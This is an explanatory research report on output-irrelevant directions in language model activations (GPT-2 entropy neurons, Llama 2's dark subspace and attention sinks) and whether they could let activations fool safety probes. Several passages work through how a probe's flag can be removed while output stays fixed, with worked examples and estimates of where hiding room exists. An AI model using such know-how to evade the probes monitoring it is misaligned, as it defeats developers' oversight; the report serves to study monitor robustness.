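# Directions in language model activations that do not affect the output, and whether they can hide something from a probe

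## Background: activations, probes and what "no effect on the output" means

A language model takes a piece of text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Along the way, the model computes many intermediate results, each a long list of numbers. The list it computes at one layer for one position in the text is called an activation. AI developers now run small classifiers, called probes, on activations to catch harmful use as it happens.

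An activation can be pictured as a point in a space of several hundred or several thousand dimensions. Moving the point in some directions changes what the model writes, while moving it in others has little or no effect. A probe's output may also depend on those other directions, in which case it could in principle change from "harmful" to "harmless" while the text stayed the same word for word. Whether this matters in practice depends on how many such directions a model has, how heavily probes rely on them, and what counts as "the same" output.

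### From text to the next token

The models in this report are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, and its layers then update that vector. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. It has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back in, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later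 layer cancels it.

A layer has two blocks. The first, the attention block, moves information between positions. At a given position, each of several attention heads assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, applies a linear transformation to the vectors at those positions, and adds their weighted sum to the residual stream at the current position. Information therefore only moves forward in the text. The second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one that is typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. It then adds the result to the residual stream.

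After the last layer come three more steps. A final normalization rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, then turns the vector into one score per token, the logits. Softmax turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i. Only the differences between logits matter in this formula: if every logit goes up by 5, the probabilities stay where they were. Finally the program picks a token, either the one with the highest logit (greedy decoding) or a random draw according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

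An activation's layer determines which later computations it can affect. In the equations in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), each layer's attention takes its input from the layer before. The vector that leaves the last layer therefore goes only to the unembedding and its normalization. An activation in a middle layer feeds into every later layer, at its own position and, through attention, at all the positions after it.

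### What a probe is, and why developers use them

To build a linear probe, a developer runs the model over texts with known labels, say "harmful" and "harmless", saves the activations at some layer, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score

s = w · x + b

comes out high for harmful texts and low for harmless ones. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe raises a flag. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, pass the score through a sigmoid function to turn it into a probability. They also average over a sliding window of tokens, so that one odd token cannot flag a whole conversation. A probe can predict a quantity instead of a yes or no. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, define such regression probes and use one to predict a person's year of birth from the activation at the last token of the name.

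According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár et al., Google DeepMind, 2026), Alain and Bengio introduced probes in 2016 to find out what information a frozen network's internal states contain, and later work adapted them into safety monitors. Their main advantage as monitors is low cost, because they reuse activations that the model has to compute anyway. Having a second language model read everything the first one reads and writes can double the cost if the second is about as capable. In the Gemini paper, the best probes for cyberattack requests performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe's result was uncertain to the language model brought the error below what either achieved alone, though with wide error bars. Google has since deployed such probes in the public version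 of Gemini.

Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, built a two-stage safeguard in which a linear probe screens all traffic. Only what it flags goes on to a second check, which takes more computation and combines a probe with a separate classifier model. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of their earlier single classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest advantage over reading text. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, its probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model reading the same material caught 72.7%. Running the probe on one additional GPU lowered the system's throughput by 0.6%. The probe is a small recurrent network, not a linear probe, with about 350,000 parameters, and it carries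 a summary forward from token to token. It was also trained on over a million labeled passages, so its advantage may not come from the activations alone.

Besides using little compute, probes can complement classifiers that read text. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probes and text classifiers seemed to pick up different signals, so the two together did better than either alone. This is useful for monitoring, but it also raises a concern. If an activation holds information that is hard to get from the text, some of that information may lie in directions that don't affect the text.

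A linear probe uses very little of an activation. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) proves that a linear probe choosing among K answers depends on at most K − 1 directions. A probe that picks among eleven positions in a text depends on at most ten directions, out of at least 1,024. A yes-or-no probe depends on only one, the direction of w, so moving the activation perpendicular to w does not change the probe's score. Moving it along a direction that does not affect the output changes the score only if w has a component along that direction.

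### Null space, row space and singular values

Linear algebra has a name for directions without effect. The null space of a matrix M is the set of all vectors v with Mv = 0. If v is in the null space, then

M(x + v) = Mx + Mv = Mx

so adding v to an activation x changes nothing that M computes. The row space is the set of all combinations of M's rows. It is the orthogonal complement of the null space: every vector splits in exactly one way into a row-space part and a null-space part, perpendicular to each other, and M's result depends on the row-space part only.

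A matrix with fewer rows than columns must have a null space. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) studies image models with such matrices. One model turns a vector of 192 numbers into scores for 100 classes, so at least 92 dimensions do not affect the scores. The paper uses fixed random directions in the null space to test whether it holds anything of interest. In a model that estimates the orientation of surfaces in photographs, a nonlinear measure of how well these directions track the difficulty of each pixel rose during training from about 0.009 to 0.015, on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear measure hardly changed. So information can build up in directions that do not affect the output, though a random direction picks up little of it.

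A language model's unembedding has the opposite shape. GPT-2's has 50,257 rows and 768 columns, and nothing about those numbers forces any direction to map to zero. What one can look for is directions that map to almost zero, and the tool for this is the singular value decomposition. It writes any matrix as

M = U Σ Vᵀ

where the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one in the space of activations. Each of them comes with a singular value, the factor by which M stretches it. If an activation moves a distance of 1 along a direction with singular value 20, the logits as a whole move by 20. With a singular value of 0.01 they move by 0.01, and with a singular value of zero the direction is in the null space proper.

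The directions with the smallest singular values span the effective null space, but where to put the cutoff is a choice. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes a fixed number of directions, starting from the smallest singular value, while *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) puts the cutoff where the singular values drop sharply. Movement within the effective null space leaves the logits nearly unchanged only if it is small enough. A move of length 1,000 along a direction with singular value 0.01 still shifts the logits by 10, which is a large change.

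The null space of a single matrix covers only the last layer (apart from the normalization) and a few other places where one matrix acts on the activations, such as the hidden layer of an MLP. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that this hidden layer affects the output only through the MLP's second matrix, so a change in that matrix's null space leaves the predictions exactly as they were. Other activations affect the output through the whole rest of the network, which is not linear. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, extend the definition to this case. For any function ψ and any set X of activations, their behavioral null space consists of the vectors v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X. Unlike the null space of a matrix, it may contain v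 but not 10v, and it may lose vectors when X grows.

### Splitting the probe's weights

Now take a probe with weights w and a set of output-irrelevant directions N, for instance the null space of the unembedding. Split the weights into a part inside N and a part perpendicular to it:

w = w_N + w_R

When the activation changes by a vector δ, the probe's score changes by w · δ = w_N · δ + w_R · δ. The output stays fixed only if δ lies in N. In that case w_R · δ is zero, because w_R is perpendicular to everything in N, and the score changes by w_N · δ. The score can therefore change while the output stays fixed only if w_N, the part of the weights inside the output-irrelevant directions, is nonzero.

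A small example has three coordinates and two possible tokens. The activation is (2, 1, 3), and the logits of the two tokens are simply its first two coordinates, so the unembedding has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and its null space is the third axis. The probe has weights (0.5, 0, 1), no constant, and a threshold of 2. Its score is

0.5 · 2 + 0 · 1 + 1 · 3 = 4

which is above the threshold, so the probe raises a flag. Set the third coordinate to 0, and the score falls to 1. The flag is gone, and the logits are still (2, 1). In terms of the split, w_N is (0, 0, 1) and w_R is (0.5, 0, 0), and the whole drop of 3 came through w_N. (A real model's final normalization would rescale both logits when the third coordinate changed, a complication that GPT-2 puts to use.)

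The length of w_N also determines how far the activation must move within N to lower the score from s to a threshold τ. The minimum distance is (s − τ) / |w_N|. In the example, this is (4 − 2) / 1 = 2, which takes the third coordinate from 3 to 1. If another probe's score were also 2 above its threshold, but its weight on the third coordinate were only 0.1, the minimum distance would be 2 / 0.1 = 20.

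If w pointed in a random direction, the share of its squared length inside N would on average be the number of dimensions of N divided by the number of dimensions of the whole space, or 1% if N has 1% of the dimensions. But training does not choose w at random. Emneby and colleagues use "dead weight" to mean large probe weight on a direction that has next to no effect on the model's output, and they show that a common way of fitting probes can produce a lot of it. A nonlinear probe like that of Alfano and colleagues has no single w to split, but the same reasoning holds for small changes in the activation if w is replaced by the gradient of the score at the current activation.

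### Same logits, same token, same text

So far, "the output" has meant the logits at one position. That is one of three things people can mean when they say a change to an activation did not affect the output.

*Same logits* means that every score at this position is unchanged. This is slightly stricter than requiring identical probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the logits but not the softmax probabilities.

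*Same token*, a much looser condition, means that the model picks the same token at this position. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2026) divides the space of last-layer activations into regions by most likely next token, and maps a slice of it for a small Qwen-2 model. The activation for "The quick brown fox" is in the region for "jumps", and the one for "https://" is in the region for "www". An activation inside a region can move some distance in any direction, including directions in the row space, before it reaches a border. The distance to the border with another token's region is the gap between the two tokens' logits divided by the length of the difference between their rows. In the three-coordinate example, this distance is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

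This has a consequence for probes. Take a second probe with weights (1, 1, 0) and the same threshold of 2. It has no weight in the null space, so as long as the logits stay fixed its score does too. Under the looser standards its score can move a long way:

| Activation | Logits | Probabilities | Top token | Score, weights (0.5, 0, 1) | Score, weights (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | 2, 1 | 73%, 27% | first | 4 | 3 |
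| (2, 1, 0) | 2, 1 | 73%, 27% | first | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 3) | 1, 0 | 73%, 27% | first | 3.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0, 3) | 0.5, 0 | 62%, 38% | first | 3.25 | 0.5 |

In the third row, both logits have dropped by 1. The probabilities are unchanged, but the second probe has gone from flag to no flag. In the last row, the model is less confident, but its top token is the same. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons with a similar effect in the last layer of several models. These neurons change how confident the model is but rarely change its top token. If the program draws tokens at random, confidence also matters, because it affects which token is drawn even when the top token stays the same.

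*Same text* means that everything the model writes from this position on is unchanged. This includes the token at this position, so *same text* is stricter than *same token*, and far stricter for most activations, because later positions draw on this one through attention. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how a small perturbation at one position in a middle layer shifts the final-layer vector at that position and at every position after it. A change that doesn't affect the next token may still change the token chosen fifty positions later, after which the two texts diverge. In Meyer and colleagues' map, the next token depends only on the last position's final vector, but the next n tokens depend on the vectors of the whole prompt, and the regions that lead to one particular continuation shrink exponentially as n grows.

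Neither *same logits* nor *same text* is a stricter condition than the other. A change in a middle layer could leave the logits at its own position exactly as they were and still alter what attention picks up from that position at the next one. Every logit could also shift slightly for a thousand tokens without changing which tokens are chosen. No attention head takes the last layer's vector as input, so a change to that vector can affect the rest of the text only through the token that the program picks. Under greedy decoding, if that token is the same, the rest of the text is too.

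Someone who wanted to mislead a probe and still get a useful answer would care whether the text changed, or perhaps only whether its meaning did. Experiments often measure something narrower, such as the logits at a single position, because it is easier to measure. Finding no effect there does not guarantee that the text or its meaning is unaffected. Grant and colleagues built a toy network in which an altered activation gives the expected class as long as a number supplied by the context stays below 0.75. Above 0.75 the network switches to a different class, which no natural activation would produce until that number reached 1. Someone who tested the alteration only in contexts below 0.75 would conclude that it was harmless. Ruling out such surprises would require testing every possible context, which Grant and colleagues note is not feasible in practice.

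## GPT-2's unembedding and the neurons that write where it barely reads

The vector that leaves the last layer is the simplest place to look for output-irrelevant directions, because only the final normalization and the unembedding come after it. GPT-2 Small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so its unembedding need not have a null space. Even so, about a dozen directions barely affect the logits through the unembedding. A few neurons in the last layer write strongly into those directions but still change the model's output through the normalization.

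### Changes that have exactly no effect

Some changes have no effect for reasons that follow from the formulas alone. GPT-2's normalization, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant:

LN(x) = γ · (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

Here γ holds the learned weights, β holds the learned constants, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

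Subtracting the mean cancels any number added to all 768 entries at once, so the direction in which all entries are equal (the mean direction) has no effect on the output. Stolfo and colleagues note that this is true at every layer of GPT-2, because the attention and MLP blocks also apply a LayerNorm to whatever they read from the residual stream. A linear probe on the raw residual stream doesn't subtract the mean, so adding 1 to every entry would change its score by the sum of its weights without changing the text.

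The division cancels the vector's overall scale, apart from the effect of ε. Doubling the last layer's vector doubles a probe's w · x but leaves the logits almost unchanged. The scale matters in earlier layers because the vectors that later layers add to the stream don't grow with it.

The third invariance is that softmax gives the same probabilities when the same constant is added to every logit. There may be no direction in activation space that shifts all the logits by exactly the same amount, but a direction that nearly does so has little effect on the probabilities, even if it changes the logits a lot. Stolfo and colleagues therefore subtract the unembedding's average over the vocabulary before they look for weak directions.

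Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean. The scale invariance and the constant-logit invariance still hold, but a move along the mean direction, such as adding 1 to every entry, now affects the output as a move in any other direction would.

### A dozen weak directions

Any other directions that do not affect the output at this step must come from the learned weights. Stolfo and colleagues multiplied γ into the unembedding and computed the singular values of the result. The values drop sharply to near zero around index 755 of 768, and they treat the last 12 directions as GPT-2's effective null space. One of the 12 is probably the mean direction, which leaves about 11 that do not follow from the formulas.

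*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) found a similar number in a different way. Its method for estimating a model's width from its outputs worked almost perfectly on other models but gave 757 for GPT-2 Small instead of 768. At the model's default 16-bit precision, the final vectors from 10,000 queries varied in only 757 directions. At 64-bit precision, they varied in all 768, but about a dozen singular values were far smaller than the rest.

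The count still depends on the cutoff. *Context Copying Modulation*, which also looks for a sharp drop, counts 40 directions in the same model. Its counts for Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 1.4B and Phi-1.5 are 96, 96, 48 and 48, each exactly 3/128 of the model's width. Four models are unlikely to all have a sharp drop at the same fraction, so these counts may reflect a rule for choosing the cutoff more than a property of the models.

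Training may produce such directions partly because of dropout, a technique that sets random entries of the activations to zero. Dropout rewards a model for storing information redundantly, which could make the rows of the unembedding more dependent on one another. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M, a small open research model, that differ only in dropout. The version with dropout had generally lower singular values, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. This is one comparison on one small model, but it suggests that a training setting can affect the size of the effective null space.

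### How Stolfo and colleagues found the entropy neurons

A neuron here is one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP. When active, it adds a multiple of its output vector, a fixed set of weights, to the residual stream. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a few last-layer neurons whose output vectors are very long but barely favor any token over another. Raising the activation of one of these neurons made the normalization's divisor much larger and the probabilities more spread out, while the tokens' ranking stayed largely the same. The paper calls them entropy neurons because entropy is the standard measure of how spread out probabilities are.

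These neurons have long output vectors, which suggests they do something useful. GPT-2 was trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, so weights that contributed nothing should have shrunk.

To find these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues measured the length of each neuron's output vector. They also computed the cosine between that vector and each token's row in the unembedding, and took the variance of these cosines over the vocabulary. A low variance means the neuron changes all logits about equally, or hardly at all. Among the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer, they picked six with a long output vector and a low variance. All six write almost exclusively into the effective null space.

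To find out how these neurons affect the output, the researchers ran GPT-2 on 25,600 tokens of web text. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the loss (the negative log probability of the actual next token) changed. This change is the neuron's total effect. They then repeated the experiment while holding the normalization's divisor at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect on the logits. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total, in some cases a small fraction of it.

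The team found similar neurons in Llama 2 7B, where it treated the 40 weakest directions (about 1% of the width) as the null space. In GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, about 80% of these neurons' effect went through the normalization. In Pythia and Google's Gemma 2B, the share was only 30 to 40%.

Removing the normalization is a more drastic test. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 in which a fixed linear scaling replaces every LayerNorm. Fixing any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. Fine-tuning with LayerNorm in place also reduced the neurons' effect, so part of the drop may come from fine-tuning, but only removing LayerNorm eliminated the effect completely.

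The neurons seem to limit the loss from confident mistakes. In one example from Stolfo and colleagues, a web text misspells "mesotherapy". After "Mes", GPT-2 confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy", and entropy neuron 2378 keeps the loss from rising sharply. They also gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row. GPT-2 becomes very confident during the repetition, and keeping this neuron from rising above its earlier average cut the remaining entropy by up to 70%. So the effective null space holds information about the text that a probe could detect, such as whether the text is repeating.

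### What added length does to the probabilities

Wendler (2024), in *Confidence regulation using null-space of output embeddings*, gives a short derivation. Let W be the unembedding, z the state after the last layer, and t a vector in the null space of W. If the normalization simply divides by the vector's length, the logits become

W(z + t) / |z + t| = Wz / |z + t|

The numerator is the same as without t, so t affects the logits only through the length in the denominator.

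Suppose z has length 10, and the logits of the two leading tokens differ by 3. The first token is then e³, or about 20, times as likely as the second. Now a neuron adds a null-space vector of length 10, perpendicular to z. The new length is √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1, so every logit is multiplied by 10/14.1 ≈ 0.71. The gap falls from 3 to 2.1, which makes the first token only about 8 times as likely as the second. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of the second would rise from 5% to 11%. A program that samples tokens would then pick it about twice as often, which could change the text that follows.

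In the idealized calculation, the ranking of the tokens cannot change, so greedy decoding would produce the same text. GPT-2 departs from this ideal because its null space is only approximate and because β adds a fixed amount to each logit that doesn't shrink with the rest.

*Context Copying Modulation* measured how often altering entropy neurons changes a model's answer under greedy decoding. Its prompts state something false and then begin the same sentence again. Given "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is", Phi-1.5 answers "English". With its entropy neurons fixed at their averages, it answers "Japanese". The paper counted switches between the answer a model had learned, the one in the prompt, and anything else. Fixing the neurons at their averages caused switches in 0.1 to 1% of prompts across five models. Setting them about three standard deviations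 above average instead raised the rate to 7.8% in GPT-2 and 99.5% in Llama 3 8B. The top token is therefore fairly stable only when the neurons change by ordinary amounts.

A null-space vector can also make the state shorter. The new length satisfies

|z + t|² = |z|² + 2 z · t + |t|²

and if z already has a component pointing the opposite way, the middle term is negative. Adding t can then raise the model's confidence. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found a neuron that does this, which it calls an anti-entropy neuron. It also found cases in which raising an entropy neuron lowered the entropy.

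For a probe, the important case is a change that keeps the activation's length constant. In the earlier example, the activation is (2, 1, 3), the logits are its first two coordinates, and the probe has weights (0.5, 0, 1) and a threshold of 2. Suppose a normalization now divides the activation by its length before the unembedding, and the probe reads the activation before that step. Setting the third coordinate to 0 still removes the flag, but it shortens the vector from 3.74 to 2.24, which raises both logits by a factor of 1.67. Setting it to −3 keeps the length and both logits the same, while the probe's score falls from 4 to −2.

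The normalization thus rules out changes in the null-space component's length, but not in its direction. If the null space has 12 dimensions, the state can still move freely in 11 of them. This geometric argument doesn't show that a model ever produces such states on its own.

### Newer models have no sharp drop

GPT-2's dozen weak directions are not typical. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, examined the weakest 5% of directions in seven Pythia models, Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. Xu found that the singular values decline smoothly into this band, and that their mean square within it is 31 to 41% of the mean square over all directions. The only nearly null directions in these models are two in Qwen3-8B and three in Qwen3-1.7B, where a few of the normalization's learned weights are close to zero.

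Xu then tested whether the weak band affects the prediction of the next token. For 1,024 documents per model, Xu replaced the final vector's component in the band with its average over other documents, and compared the effect with that of changes of the same length in random directions. Xu kept the normalization's divisor fixed, which ruled out the route that entropy neurons use. As expected, changes in the weak band moved the logits less than random changes did. But they changed the top token more often, in 25 to 48% of documents depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29% for random changes.

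The explanation is that a singular value counts every token equally, while the probabilities depend almost entirely on a few plausible tokens. For small changes, the shift in the probabilities (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is approximately

½ Var_p(δ)

where δ is the list of logit changes and the variance weights each token by its probability p. Xu's example is the sentence "She poured the milk into the", after which a model might be split evenly between "cup" and "glass". Raising one of these logits by a small amount h and lowering the other by h shifts the probabilities by h²/2. Doing the same to two implausible tokens moves the logits just as far and shifts the probabilities by almost nothing. In all ten models, the weak band contains several times its proportional share of the difference between the two leading tokens' rows. The vocabulary as a whole varies little along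 these directions, but the tokens competing for first place often do.

In the median document, changes in the weak band raised the loss about as much as random changes did, and most of the excess came from the worst tenth of documents. Even so, a low singular value in these models is an unreliable sign that a direction does not affect the output.

This matters for detectors that rely on weak directions, such as the one in *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which reads only the weakest 5% or so of the unembedding's directions to predict whether an answer is false. On a set of trivia questions, it scored a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one about 93% of the time, in both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On two other question sets the figure was 84 to 89%, against 60 to 76% for a detector that read randomly chosen singular directions. *HARP* calls the weak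 directions a "reasoning subspace" and reports that removing them preserves the top-ranked tokens. Xu repeated the removal in Llama 3.1 8B on web text, and the top token stayed first in only 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals of equal length. The prompts and scoring differed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But Xu's result makes it doubtful that one could change what this detector reads in Llama 3.1 without often changing the next token too.

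The entropy mechanism also appears in a newer model, Gemma 2 2B. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied this model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of learned directions. A pair of opposite directions near the unembedding's null space correlated strongly with the output's entropy, apparently through RMSNorm. Other directions in the same region had a negligible effect on entropy.

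### Where the residual stream varies

A probe learns from differences between activations, so it also matters which directions activations vary along most across prompts. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared these directions with the prediction direction, which is the unembedding's row for the token the model is about to predict. In ten instruction-tuned models, the prediction direction was nearly perpendicular to them. The angle was 84 to 87 degrees averaged over all layers, and 73 to 82 degrees at the last layer.

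Guda takes this as a sign that models keep most of their variation away from the readout. But the average over layers is close to what chance would give, because nearly any two directions in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, a random direction makes an angle of about 89 degrees with any given axis, and about 87 degrees with the space spanned by twelve axes. At the last layer, the prediction direction is closer to the main directions of variation than a random direction would be.

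A direction perpendicular to the prediction direction can still affect the output, because the next token also depends on the logits of competing tokens, and later tokens depend on much else. Guda tested this by scrambling activations about 70% of the way through the network at every step of generation. Scrambling only the few directions of greatest variance perpendicular to the prediction direction changed the text almost at once, at token 1.2 on average. Scrambling twelve random directions also changed the text, at token 23 on average.

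Xu measured variance relative to the unembedding's singular directions instead. In the residual stream just before the last layer and one layer earlier, the weakest 5% of directions held 1.5 to 6.6 times their proportional share of the variance, or roughly 8 to 33% of the total. The nearly null directions in the Qwen3 models are especially active. In Qwen3-8B, two of them accounted for 43% of the squared length of the changes Xu made in a band of 205 directions. A probe trained on these activations would have access to plenty of variation in directions that the unembedding barely reads.

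## Llama 2's weakest output directions and the attention they control

A direction that barely affects the logits directly can still matter because every later layer also takes the residual stream as input. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, tested this in Meta's Llama 2 models by deleting the unembedding's weakest directions after one layer at a time. Deleting them after an early layer ruined the generated text, and most of the damage came from deleting them at the first token.

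### The dark subspace

Cancedda takes the singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix and calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark", after dark matter. Llama 2 13B's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so its dark subspace has 256. The singular values there are small but not zero.

The study began with the hypothesis, also relevant to hiding, that a model might keep information about the text as a whole in the dark subspace, where later layers could use it without affecting the next-token prediction. The weights of several MLPs and attention heads make them write mostly into dark directions, which gave the hypothesis some support. A simpler explanation was that those components might be useless, and training might have steered their output to where it does no harm. If so, deleting the dark part of an activation should not worsen the model's predictions.

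### Deleting directions with spectral filters

To find out, Cancedda sorted the 5,120 directions by singular value and cut them into 20 bands of 256. A spectral filter keeps the first k bands of a vector x and deletes the rest:

x → V_k V_kᵀ x

where the columns of V_k are the directions in the first k bands. With k = 19, the filter deletes only the dark subspace. A gentler version deletes only what is dark for both the unembedding and the embedding, the table from which the model takes its starting vectors. Cancedda applied such filters to the output of one MLP, or to the whole residual stream after one layer, while the model read 405 English web texts (13,268 tokens). The measure was the average loss, and deleting the same number of random directions served as the comparison.

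The MLPs in layers 0 and 3 of Llama 2 13B (the first and fourth layers) mattered far more than the others. When the filter acted on the layer-3 MLP, the loss stayed high no matter how many other bands the filter let through, and fell only when it let through the dark band too. Filtering the residual stream just after layer 3 also raised the loss considerably, even when the filter removed little.

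Deleting the dark components severely damaged the generated text, which shows that they matter to the model's output. One prompt advertised flights to see grizzly bears in Alaska. When the gentler filter deleted the darkest 10% of directions after layer 3, the model produced strings of stray letters and numbers. Deleting a random 10% at the same place made the model repeat one sentence about beauty. After layer 10, the model answered fluently with a random 10% deleted, but with the darkest 10% deleted it still failed, repeating a short phrase over and over.

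### Why the first token carries a large dark vector

The explanation lies in the weighted sum that each attention head adds to the residual stream. At position t, this sum is

Σ_{s ≤ t} a_{s,t} W h_s

Here h_s is the vector at position s, W is the head's linear map, and a_{s,t} is the weight that the head puts on position s. These weights come from a softmax, so they add up to 1. A head that specializes in computer code has nothing useful to add to a sentence about bears, but it can't set all its weights to zero. It can still add almost nothing by putting nearly all its weight on a position where W h_s is tiny. Such a position is called an attention sink, a term Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2023.

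In Llama 2, the main sink is the first position, which always holds a special beginning-of-text token. Cancedda found that in every head, W shortens this token's vector much more than other tokens' vectors. Suppose W h_s has length 0.1 for the first token and 10 for all others. A head that puts 98% of its weight on the first token then adds a vector of length at most 0.98 · 0.1 + 0.02 · 10 ≈ 0.3. If it put all its weight on other tokens, it could add a vector of length 10. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head of this kind in Google's Gemma 7B. The head appears to become active only when the previous token is an apostrophe, and the vector it would copy from the beginning-of-text token is shorter than the one it would copy from any other token.

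The layer-3 MLP marks the first token as a sink by adding a very long and almost entirely dark vector to the residual stream at that position. The vector stays there until the last few layers replace it with a prediction of the text's first word. Until then, heads with nothing to contribute can attend to it. A filter that deletes the vector removes the sink, so the heads attend to ordinary tokens instead and copy content from them that doesn't belong. Cancedda suggests that this over-copying explains the repetitive text. A direction that the unembedding nearly ignores at one position can therefore be essential to the predictions at every later position.

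Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the same event by a different route. They looked for extreme values in single entries of the residual stream, and in Llama 2 7B and 13B they arrived at the same MLPs as Cancedda. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B follow the pattern too: one early MLP writes the huge values, and one or two of the last ones cancel them. In the affected entries, the MLP's output is roughly

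λ (s · h)²

where h is the normalized input, s is a direction that all these entries share, and λ is a very large number. Because of the square, a token whose input lines up with s gets an enormous output, while most tokens get almost none.

### The swap experiment

The filters had deleted dark components at every position, so they could not show which positions mattered. Cancedda therefore ran a second version that swapped each token's dark components with those of the token at the same position and layer in another text. The swap did not change the first token, because later tokens cannot influence it and its vector is the same in every text. All other tokens ended up with components unrelated to their own text.

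Deleting the dark band raised the loss sharply, but exchanging it did not. The loss also rose sharply in a third run, in which Cancedda filtered only the first token and left the others intact. The first token therefore accounts for most of the effect. The exchange had also left ordinary tokens with dark components of a natural size, which might have protected them, but the third run shows that the loss rises even when those tokens are intact.

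There may therefore be room to hide something from a probe at ordinary tokens, but little at sinks. A large change to the first token's dark component would disturb attention throughout the text. That component also contains no information about a user's request, and in Llama 2 it can't be changed by choosing a different prompt. At ordinary tokens, the dark components differ from text to text, and the average prediction seems to depend on them only weakly.

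Some later tokens may also be sinks. Cancedda identified tokens that consistently received strong attention from the tokens after them, which occurred in about 3% of token-layer combinations. From around layer 13, these tokens' vectors were much darker than average and, as inputs to the attention heads, more similar to the first token's vector.

The swap experiment measured loss on existing texts. It used no probe, and it did not test whether the model would have written the same text, or even picked the same next token. Average loss over thousands of tokens can stay almost the same while a few predictions change completely.

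### Deleting a quarter of the directions but keeping the sink

If the sink matters most, a filter that keeps the dark band should do less damage. Cancedda built filters that keep the first k bands and the dark band, and delete the bands in between. With k = 14, the filter removes 1,280 of the 5,120 directions, and applying it after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Other filters of this kind that remove 10 to 20% of the directions left the model's writing coherent, whichever layer they were applied after.

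A rise of 0.27 in loss is small for such a large deletion, but it lowered the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) from about 8.5% to 6.5%. As a group, then, the deleted directions do affect the output. The coherent samples do not show that the text stayed the same, because the program drew tokens at random and the continuations would have differed from run to run even without a filter.

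### What ordinary tokens use the dark subspace for

*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the swap in two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and measured more than the average loss. The researchers swapped the weakest 205 of 4,096 directions in four consecutive layers at a time, left the first token unchanged, and restored each vector's original length. On ordinary text, the loss stayed close to normal for most groups of layers, as Cancedda's result suggests it would.

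The swaps did impair copying. The researchers gave the models a string of 64 random tokens followed by the same string again, which an unmodified model continues almost perfectly. In Qwen3-8B, swaps in the early and middle layers brought accuracy on the repeated half close to zero. As a control, the researchers swapped enough directions from the middle of the spectrum to raise the loss on Wikipedia text by the same amount, and copying stayed largely intact. Llama 3.1 lost less accuracy than Qwen3-8B, but still more than it did with the control swap.

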